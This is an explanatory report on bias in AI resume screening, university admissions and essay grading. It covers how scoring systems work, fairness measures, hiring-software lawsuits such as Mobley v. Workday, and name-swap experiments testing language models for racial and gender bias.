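# Bias in Automated Resume Screening, University Admissions and Essay Grading, and How to Check for It

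## How do these systems work, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

Automated screening and grading systems are programs that score or rank something a person has written. Employers use them to decide which job applications a recruiter opens first, or opens at all. Exam bodies and teachers use them to mark essays, and some universities use them to help read applications. Early versions counted keywords or measured features such as sentence length. Newer ones contain a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict or represent text. Critics who call such a system biased may mean any of several faults, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

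### How common they are

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely depending on who runs the survey. SHRM, the US association for human-resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. These figures are approximate because the answers are unweighted and SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

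Recruiting includes writing job adverts, so figures for AI use in recruiting don't show how many employers use it to rank applicants. An earlier SHRM survey, of 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025, measured resume screening separately. It found that 43% of organisations used AI in HR, 51% of those apparently used it for recruiting, and 44% of the recruiting users screened resumes with it. If each percentage is a share of the previous group, roughly one employer in ten had AI screening resumes in early 2025. The share of applicants screened this way was probably higher, since large employers adopt such software most. Polls by companies with a commercial interest report much higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a 2026 poll by Resume Genius, a resume-writing business, in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies used AI in hiring and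 35% said it screened or ranked applications.

In US schools, machine marking is routine on some state tests but still unusual in the classroom. Ohio finished moving all its state tests to machine scoring in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of state-test essays in the year before the state brought in new tests, the magazine Government Technology reported. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a probability sample of 545 US teachers, found that 62% had used AI for work and that 15% of those, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports a similar share from a 2024 international survey of lower secondary teachers, in which about a third used AI and 26% of those users assessed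 or graded student work with it. In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers, 58% said they got no guidance at all on using AI for grading and feedback (Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, 2026).

### The route of one resume

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested screening software on resumes, including one for an invented backend software engineer. The applicant has three years' experience in the programming language Go and has worked with web interfaces, SQL databases and automated testing. Suppose an employer receives this resume as a file.

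First, software extracts the text from the file and often sorts it into fields. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline they built at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. It uses a language model to rewrite each resume and job posting as a short English text in a fixed order: role, skills, speciality, expertise, education, domains. Any information dropped or garbled in this step is missing from every later step.

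What happens next depends on the product. One common design uses an embedding model, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The software makes one list for the resume and one for the posting, and compares them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With only two numbers per text, a resume at (3, 4) and a posting at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. The software then sorts the applicants by similarity and passes those above a cutoff, such as the top 20 or the top 50. The calculation doesn't check whether the engineer knows SQL. The SQL line moves the resume's numbers closer to the posting's, but everything else on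 the page affects those numbers too.

The other design gives an instructed language model the job requirements, the screening rules and the resume, and asks for a verdict. Roy and colleagues compared six forms of answer: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. The form matters a good deal. When they removed three required qualifications from the engineer's resume, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. The same model shortlisted the weakened resume every time when asked for a plain yes or no.

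Scores from different models are not on a common scale. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff score that best matched the model's own yes-or-no answers, and found cutoffs of 53, 56, 73 and 73. A resume that scores 60 would therefore pass with two of the models and fail with the other two. An employer who changes models but keeps the old cutoff has changed the hiring rule, perhaps without noticing.

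In the last step, a recruiter usually opens the ranked list or shortlist, which sometimes shows a score and a few lines of stated reasons next to each name. Roy and colleagues found that these reasons often did not fit the decision. The recruiter may never open the applications below the cutoff, in which case the software has decided them, regardless of the employer's policy on human control.

### Two ways to mark an essay

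Automated essay scoring also comes in two designs. The older one learns from essays that people have already marked. Kwako and Ormerod, who both work for the testing company Cambium, give an example in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (2024). They trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on about 12,400 essays from a public collection of 25,488 persuasive essays by students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 set topics. For each essay, the model produced a number, and the training procedure compared it with the human mark and adjusted the model to shrink the squared difference. After many passes, the model could predict the human mark on 10,356 essays that had played no part in training.

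A scorer of this kind depends on the marked essays it was trained on. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state went back to human graders that year because Cambium's engine had not been trained on its new writing prompts. In normal years, the state's system sent 15 to 25% of essays to people, because the responses were unusual or for other reasons. In its 2024 study of a similar hybrid system, the Texas Education Agency used a target of sending 25% to people, made up of essays on which the engine had low confidence, unusual responses such as off-pattern ones, and a random sample.

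The newer design skips the training on marked essays. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, gave general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google the official Estonian marking rubric and an essay in a single input, and asked for a score with a short reason. The rubric has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, which range from counting errors to judging whether the title is "captivating" or the vocabulary rich. Across 1,545 trial-exam essays, the machine scores tended to fall within the range of the human ones. The main attraction of such a scorer is that it can start on a new topic the same day. However, it hasn't been fitted to local marking habits, and how harshly it marks can change whenever the supplier updates the model.

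### Four things called bias

**Different treatment of identical material** occurs when two applications have the same content but one does worse because of a sign of group membership, such as a name. This is close to what lawyers call disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The standard check is a correspondence experiment, in which researchers submit applications that differ only in that sign and compare the outcomes, without having to judge who deserves the job.

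**Different pass rates.** Here the comparison is between groups of real applicants, who differ in many ways. Two measures do most of the work:

selection rate = applicants in the group who pass / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women pass a screen, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 20 / 30 = 0.67. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. If four more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, so a few people can change the result. If men and women had the same underlying chance of passing, pools of this size would produce a gap at least this wide about 6 or 7 times in 100. With 10,000 of each and rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold even though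 chance could hardly explain the gap.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. A low ratio alone therefore does not establish disparate impact. A hospital that requires its surgeons to be licensed may well have unequal pass rates and still have a complete defence, because the job requires the licence.

**Different error against a trusted standard.** If there is a right answer, one can ask whether the system misses it more often, or in a worse direction, for some groups. In essay grading the usual stand-in for the right answer is a human mark, and the usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa:

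kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the paired marks) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure is the average squared gap when every human mark is paired with every machine mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if four essays have human marks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the machine gives 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average squared gap is 0.25 and the chance figure is 2, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875. If the machine gives the last essay a 2 instead, its error on that essay doubles and kappa drops to 0.5, which is four times as far below 1.

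Kappa has no sign, so it cannot tell a harsh machine from a generous one. For that there is the standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the scores

If a group's average score is 3.4 from the machine and 3.6 from human graders, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standardized difference is −0.2, meaning the machine marks that group a fifth of a standard deviation lower than people did. Kwako and Ormerod cite the usual limits as a kappa of at least 0.7 and a difference no larger than 0.15 in either direction, so this group's result would fail the second limit. The result still has to be compared with those of other groups, because a machine that scores every group at −0.2 is severe without being unfair between groups, which would require the figures to differ.

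**Measurement of the wrong quality.** A system can be consistent, and accurate by its own criteria, yet score something other than what the employer or examiner cares about. ETS, the US testing organisation, points out that many essay scorers rely on grammar, usage, mechanics and organisation, all of which AI tools now improve with minimal effort. On homework, such a scorer partly measures which students had help. A hiring screen has the same fault if it rewards fluent self-description for a job that calls for careful welding. Finding it doesn't require comparing groups, although the fault often hurts some groups more than others.

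### Passing one test and failing another

In the example of 200 men and 100 women, the screening software might delete every name and every mention of sex, then require five unbroken years of employment. Resumes that differ only in the applicant's name or sex would get the same result, so the system would pass a correspondence experiment. It could still produce the impact ratio of 0.67 if a larger share of the women had taken time out to raise children. If the employer then added points to every woman's score until the selection rates matched, the impact ratio would be 1.0, but otherwise identical resumes would get different scores depending on the applicant's sex.

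Yashwant and colleagues found a milder version of this in their embedding pipeline. They made resumes for 100 invented candidates for five jobs, then altered signs of traits such as sex, age, origin and disability, and applied nine fairness measures. For every altered version, the changes in score and the share of candidates who stayed above the cutoff were within tolerance, but the average change in rank was borderline for some. This can happen because a tiny change in score can move a candidate several places when many candidates have nearly the same score.

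They also ranked each altered resume only against others with the same alteration, so a penalty that fell equally on every older applicant, for example, would not change any ranks or shortlists. Only the score comparison could reveal it. In a real pool, older and younger applicants are ranked together, so older applicants would lose interviews because of that penalty.

Averages can hide differences in essay scoring as well. Kwako and Ormerod's scorer had an overall kappa of 0.864 and an overall standardized mean difference of −0.010, which looks close to ideal. But the difference was +0.215 on the topic of driverless cars and +0.163 on compulsory extracurricular activities, both over the 0.15 limit. Generous marking on some topics had cancelled out harsh marking on others. Differences between groups of students can cancel out in the same way. Among students with equal human marks, the machine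 scored Black students 0.07 of a standard deviation lower than White students. That is less than half the limit, but with so many essays it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Who supplies the right answer

Measuring error requires a standard to measure against, and employers seldom have one. In the example, 80 people passed the screen and 220 did not. The employer may later learn how some of the 80 perform, but it will not learn how the 220 would have performed. It therefore cannot tell how many good applicants the software turned away or whether more of them were women. The records of those it hired are also limited evidence, because they cover only people the screen selected and because supervisors' ratings can be biased.

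Researchers get round this by making test resumes whose correct order is decided in advance. Yashwant and colleagues told a language model to write some resumes that clearly fitted the job and some that clearly did not, then checked whether the ranking recovered those labels. That tests the ranking against an author's idea of a good candidate, without evidence from anyone's work. Roy and colleagues used a more modest standard, which seems sounder: removing a required qualification from a resume should not raise its score. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the resume pairs, with average agreement of 81%. But this standard only orders versions of the same resume, so it can't test how a system ranks two different people, which is the choice a recruiter faces.

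Essay grading has an advantage over resume screening and admissions because people can mark every essay, including the bad ones, but those marks may not be reliable. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay without seeing the other's score, and a third steps in if they differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% had their score raised. Students choose whether to appeal, so that figure can't be applied to all essays, but it gives some reason to doubt that markers follow a fixed standard.

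Inconsistent human marks add noise, but marks biased against a group do more damage, because a scorer trained on them will learn the bias and still show excellent agreement with the human markers. Kwako and Ormerod point out that when machine and human marks diverge for some group, the machine may be adding a bias or removing one, and the marks alone are not enough to tell which. Researchers would also need test items already known to be fair to all the groups, so that they could compare students on those items. Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public essay collection that included any.

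## What has gone wrong in hiring tools that employers used?

The best-known example of bias in hiring software is a tool that Amazon built and then dropped. Since then, applicants and a federal agency have sued several companies or filed official complaints. Those cases have clarified who can be liable for hiring software, but they have produced very few figures on how the software treats different groups.

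### Amazon's recruiting tool

Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin described the Amazon project in October 2018, citing five people familiar with it. In 2014, a team at the company began writing programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team built about 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes. It trained them on ten years of resumes sent to Amazon, most of them from men. By 2015, the team had realised that the models favoured men for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

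A model can learn to penalise women's resumes without anyone writing a rule against women. When it learns from past selections, it weights each term by how often that term went with success. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and the company hired 90 of the men and 5 of the women. Terms found mostly on women's resumes would then have a success rate near 5%, compared with 10% for men, and the model would mark them down. If the company had hired 10 of the women, the rates would have been equal, and the data would not have led a model trained to separate hired from rejected applicants to penalise those terms. But a model trained only to find resumes resembling those of past hires could still have penalised them, since 90 of the 100 hires were men. Reuters did not report which design Amazon used, so the story doesn't establish that Amazon's recruiters had themselves favoured men.

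Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. The insiders' accounts are therefore good evidence of the fault in the models, but harm to any applicant is unproven. The models scored lists of terms, and Reuters' account doesn't suggest that they contained a language model.

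### iTutorGroup's age cutoffs

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US job discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup in 2022. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that in 2020 the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. According to the agency, one rejected applicant applied again with the same details except for a later date of birth, and iTutorGroup offered her an interview. Her two applications were in effect a correspondence experiment with a sample of one, which could be enough to reveal the alleged rule because it had no exceptions.

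In 2023 iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 in a settlement, so no court ruled on the facts. The alleged fault was a one-line comparison of birth dates, with no learning from data and no language model, although many commentators called the case the EEOC's first settlement over AI in hiring. The claim was straightforward disparate treatment, and the employer that set the rule was the obvious party to sue.

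### Mobley v. Workday: can the vendor be liable?

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the software and another does the hiring. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety. He complained to the EEOC in 2021 about Workday, which sells human-resources software, and the agency dismissed the complaint in 2022, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's). He sued in February 2023, alleging mainly that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and had been rejected every time.

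Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history in a database of civil rights suits, summarizes her ruling of 12 July 2024. She threw out the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, a category for firms that find workers for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers, and she let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

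Under the agent theory, anti-discrimination law can apply to a party to which an employer delegates part of its role, such as rejecting applicants. Judge Lin therefore gave weight to Mobley's allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and did more than apply the employers' own criteria by rote. A vendor that only supplied a spreadsheet would have a much better defence.

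At that stage she had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true, so the ruling proved nothing about the software. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. That is good evidence that some step was automatic, but the timing alone can't show whether the cause was a vendor's learned score or a customer's fixed rule. An employer's own yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant holds a required licence, can also trigger an instant rejection.

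### What the challenged features do

The plaintiffs now challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's materials, then reports how well they match. The recruiter sees a label of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Workday acquired the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job's requirements. Fetch searches people already known to the employer, such as past applicants, and suggests some of them for open jobs.

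Fetch could do harm that is especially hard to notice, because the people it passes over never learn that the job existed. An applicant with a low skills score may at least get a rejection email.

It is unclear from the public record whether any of the three contains a language model. Workday told the court that Candidate Skills Match uses AI to parse text, which could describe a language model or an older method. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the court refers to an "AI recommendation system" for much of one opinion without defining the term. The case is good evidence about the liability of screening vendors in general, but it can't yet support conclusions about language models.

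### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, in which people with similar claims sue together and each must choose to join. The proposed group covered applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Workday had argued that the group had no members because the company doesn't recommend anyone. Judge Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that a person with a "low" skills score, for example, could count as having been denied a recommendation. She did not decide whether any score below "strong" would also count.

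This was a preliminary step with a lenient standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible. Its only legal effect was to let the court send a notice to possible members. Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and Judge Lin replied that the breadth of an alleged wrong was no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she included applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, ranked or screened. The plaintiffs' lawyers publicised the deadline for joining, 7 March 2026, in Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026). More than 15,000 people joined.

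The case widened again on 22 June 2026, when Judge Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, including those of people who live outside the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and she held that the law can reach conduct inside the state wherever the applicant lives. She also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so Workday can't avoid liability simply by arguing that its customers are not liable.

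One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may also pursue a claim that the software inferred disability from indirect signs. On Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Underwood says the claim concerns asthma and cancer survivorship, and that the alleged signs include employment gaps and a history of medical leave. Workday objected only that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add this claim, so the judge did not rule on its merits. She struck a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission, which does not mean she found the alleged practices lawful.

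Workday argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an appeals court later sides with Workday, the federal age claims could fail regardless of what the software did.

### The plaintiffs' evidence and Workday's replies

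To make a case for disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and show that it caused the disparity. On 14 September 2026 they asked the court to certify the suit as a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. People who fit the definition of a class are usually members unless they opt out, unlike in a collective action.

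The plaintiffs' explanation for the alleged bias resembles the Amazon story. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces existing biases. They also argue that Mobley's resume could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Workday disputes the claim about training and says its tools evaluate qualifications, not protected characteristics.

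The company set out its reply in two filings on 10 November 2026. It opposed the class action and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which would leave the members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's summary of the filings, sets out several arguments:

- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions".
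- Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, so there is no single practice to judge.
- For most of the 15,000 people in the age collective, there is no evidence that a challenged feature ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

The lack of evidence that the software scored particular people is a serious problem for the age collective. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but an employer that received applications through the platform may not have turned on a matching feature. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on such a feature and nearly 500 that had not. If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers could have used a challenged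 feature on the applicants.

Workday adds that the declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. But people joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would contain mostly rejections even if the software had a large effect. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and show whether the gap between older and younger people's selection rates widened when an employer switched a feature on. Neither side can make that comparison from the declarations.

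An age analysis is still possible in principle without recorded ages. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin cited an earlier case against Google in which the court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates as a proxy for age. Such a proxy misclassifies some people, such as those who studied late, and an expert would have to allow for that error. The reported gap in the expert's analysis still matters because the collective that Workday wants to break up exists only for the age claim.

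The expert's calculations on race or sex would be the most informative part of the plaintiffs' case. BIN 1230's account of their motion gives no selection rate or impact ratio for any group, and Bot Mutiny's story covers only Workday's side, so readers can't tell from the published arguments how large any disparity is. Judge Lin will consider whether the applicants can sue as groups at a hearing that, as of 25 November, was still set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). She could rule for either side without deciding whether the software is biased.

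### One vendor, many employers

Mobley's long run of rejections raises the question of whether one vendor's widely used screening tool can shut the same person out of a whole job market, but the rejections alone are weak evidence that this happened. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, about one applicant in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But applicants differ, and someone with a 2% chance each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time, even without a common cause. People who find work early also stop applying, so those who reach 100 applications mostly have poor odds.

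A shared tool can change who gets rejected even if every employer's selection rate stays the same. Suppose ten employers each pass 20% of the same applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has about an 11% chance of failing at all ten (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). If all ten use the same score and the same cutoff, 80% of applicants fail at all ten. Each employer still passes 20%, so nobody could see the difference from one employer's records. If the shared score also penalises older people, all ten employers reject the same older applicants.

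Workday's product probably falls between those extremes. Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant with each posting, so one person can be rated "strong" for one job and "low" for another, and many customers don't use it. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to follow the same applicants across employers and know which features each employer had turned on. Workday's November filings don't include the number of applicants its software rejected, so they can't show how often several employers rejected the same person because of the software.

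### Eightfold, Sirius XM and HireVue

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit against another maker of applicant-scoring software, could win without showing that the scores favour any group. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, they want the court to treat the company's scores as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law governs companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords or employers, and it gives people ways to see and dispute what a report contains. The theory was still before the court when Mills wrote on 1 October 2026. A win could still help later discrimination claims, because applicants could find out that a system had scored them. Workday says most members of the age collective can't show that this happened to them.

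Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025. Harper, who is Black, alleges that the company rejected him for about 150 jobs and that its applicant-tracking software, from the vendor iCIMS, used details such as postcodes and colleges as stand-ins for race. He doesn't need the agent theory because he sued the employer, not the vendor. But he has the same problem of proof as Mobley, because one person's rejections don't show how other applicants were treated. His allegations also don't establish that a language model made or influenced the decisions.

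In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups complained to the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency about a video interview held on HireVue's platform. They acted on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit, a maker of financial software, and had sought a promotion. They allege that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in the interview, then turned her down with feedback that included advice to practise "active listening". They also argue that automated speech recognition makes more mistakes with Deaf speakers, which would be a case of error rates differing between groups. HireVue denied the allegations and said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. It is therefore disputed whether any automated scoring took place, but refusing the captions could be unlawful even if none did.

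### Why the cases have produced so few figures

Most rulings so far came before any court tested the evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the alleged facts would violate the law if true, which doesn't require a selection rate. iTutorGroup settled. Amazon dropped its tool without a lawsuit, so the public knows about it only because insiders talked to a reporter.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* tried to get data, but an order in late May 2026 blocked the two most promising routes. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's decision. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but it told the court that its lawyers had chosen the data and that the tests were for legal advice. Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday had mentioned bias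 testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that disclosing the tests' existence did not waive the privilege.

Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, explains that Judge Beeler's reasoning protects the lawyers' choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them. That protection does not make the underlying facts about applicants secret, so in theory the plaintiffs could run their own test on the raw records. But Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes this part of the ruling largely to Workday's contracts, which cover who owns the data and keep each customer's records in a separate store.

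The plaintiffs therefore had to ask the employers, but some of those they subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work the problem out. Under the agent theory, a vendor can thus be held responsible for the combined effect of its software even though hundreds of its customers hold the records needed to measure that effect.

She did order Workday to hand over federal filings about its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The filings may show what Workday knew about possible disparities. But the standard federal workforce report counts employees by job category, race and sex. It omits age and rejected applicants, so no one can calculate a selection rate from it. On 24 June 2026 Judge Lin upheld the ruling on privilege.

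The plaintiffs' lawyers may also have delayed the case. In January 2026 Judge Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported. The lawyers denied that they had delayed unreasonably and said they were talking to other firms about joining the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

Other companies now have a reason to keep their bias tests private too. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct the testing. Houston Harbaugh recommends separating confidential legal testing from any testing done for regulators, and warns companies not to cite a favourable result in court unless they are ready to produce the data behind it. A vendor that follows this advice may know how its software treats older applicants, while the people suing it have to work that out from its customers'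 files.

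## Does a language model judge the same resume differently under another name?

Researchers can't see which applicants an employer's software rejected, but they can test a language model on as many invented applicants as they like, changing only the names. Much of the published evidence on bias in AI hiring comes from these correspondence experiments, which show that changing the name changes some decisions. In newer models the average gaps are usually small, and most favour women and Black applicants. The same kind of experiment on human employers finds a racial gap in the opposite direction.

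### The human baseline

Researchers changed the names on resumes to test human employers before they used the method to test software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented resumes in response to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They chose first names that were much more common among babies of one race, Black or white, in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people didn't associate with the intended race. For most adverts, they sent two stronger and two weaker resumes, and randomly gave one resume in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

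Because names were assigned at random, the resumes with white names and those with Black names had the same quality on average, so a large difference in callbacks has to come from the names. Resumes with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. A stronger resume raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by much less for Black names. The experiment measures reactions to names, which can suggest social class as well as race, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the education of mothers who had chosen each name.

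In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, and employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. Kline and colleagues still identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about only one of them.

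Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A Black applicant could therefore avoid much of the discrimination by applying elsewhere, but not if many employers used the same biased model.

This baseline may reflect screening algorithms as well as human judgment, since the companies took applications through websites that often ran on other firms' software. But the gaps varied little between software providers, so Kline and colleagues thought it unlikely that screening algorithms explained the differences between companies.

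### Embedding models in 2024

The most quoted figures on names and language models come from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested embedding models. These models rank resumes by their similarity to a job posting. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names from a list of 120 on each resume, always with the surname Williams, which is held by about as many Black people as white people. They checked whether the resumes closest to each job description came equally from every group of names. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

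The 85.1% is the share of statistical tests that came out in favour of white-associated names. The University of Washington (2024) announced that the models favoured these names 85% of the time, which could be misread as white applicants taking 85 places out of 100. The figure doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and with more than three million comparisons in the study, even a modest one could be statistically significant.

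Resumes with Black men's names did worst. In some comparisons the models favoured the other group in every test, and they never favoured Black men's names over white men's. A name could matter this much partly because resumes from the right occupation had similarity scores only 0.0437 higher, on average, than resumes from the wrong one. When Wilson and Caliskan shortened the resumes, which made the name a larger part of the text, the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2%.

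There are two reasons for caution about the racial result. All three models were built on Mistral-7B, and one was a further-trained version of another. The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names were more common than the Black ones, roughly as they are in the US population. Matching the names for frequency in a different way could reverse which race came out ahead in most tests. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore be a penalty for rare names. Such a penalty would still harm Black applicants with rare names, but it might need a different correction because its cause is different.

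The ManpowerGroup pipeline had better results, but they don't settle whether a language model judges the same resume differently under another name. The pipeline's fixed resume format has no field for a name, so the name may never reach the embedding model.

### Instructed models and the gap for Black men

Experiments on instructed models, which read the application and give a verdict, have mostly found smaller gaps, often in the other direction. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used the resumes and video interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs, obtained from a large Texas school district through a public records request. The researchers changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models then rated how strongly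 they would recommend hiring each applicant, from 1 to 5.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The gap hardly changed when the researchers replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a model that failed to detect race or sex could be mistaken for an unbiased one. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the preference for women and non-white candidates as slight. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the differences were often just a few percentage points across 11 models.

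A larger experiment produced less uniform results. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew the work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, then added a name. Compared with similar white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher and white women 0.223 higher, but Black men scored 0.303 lower.

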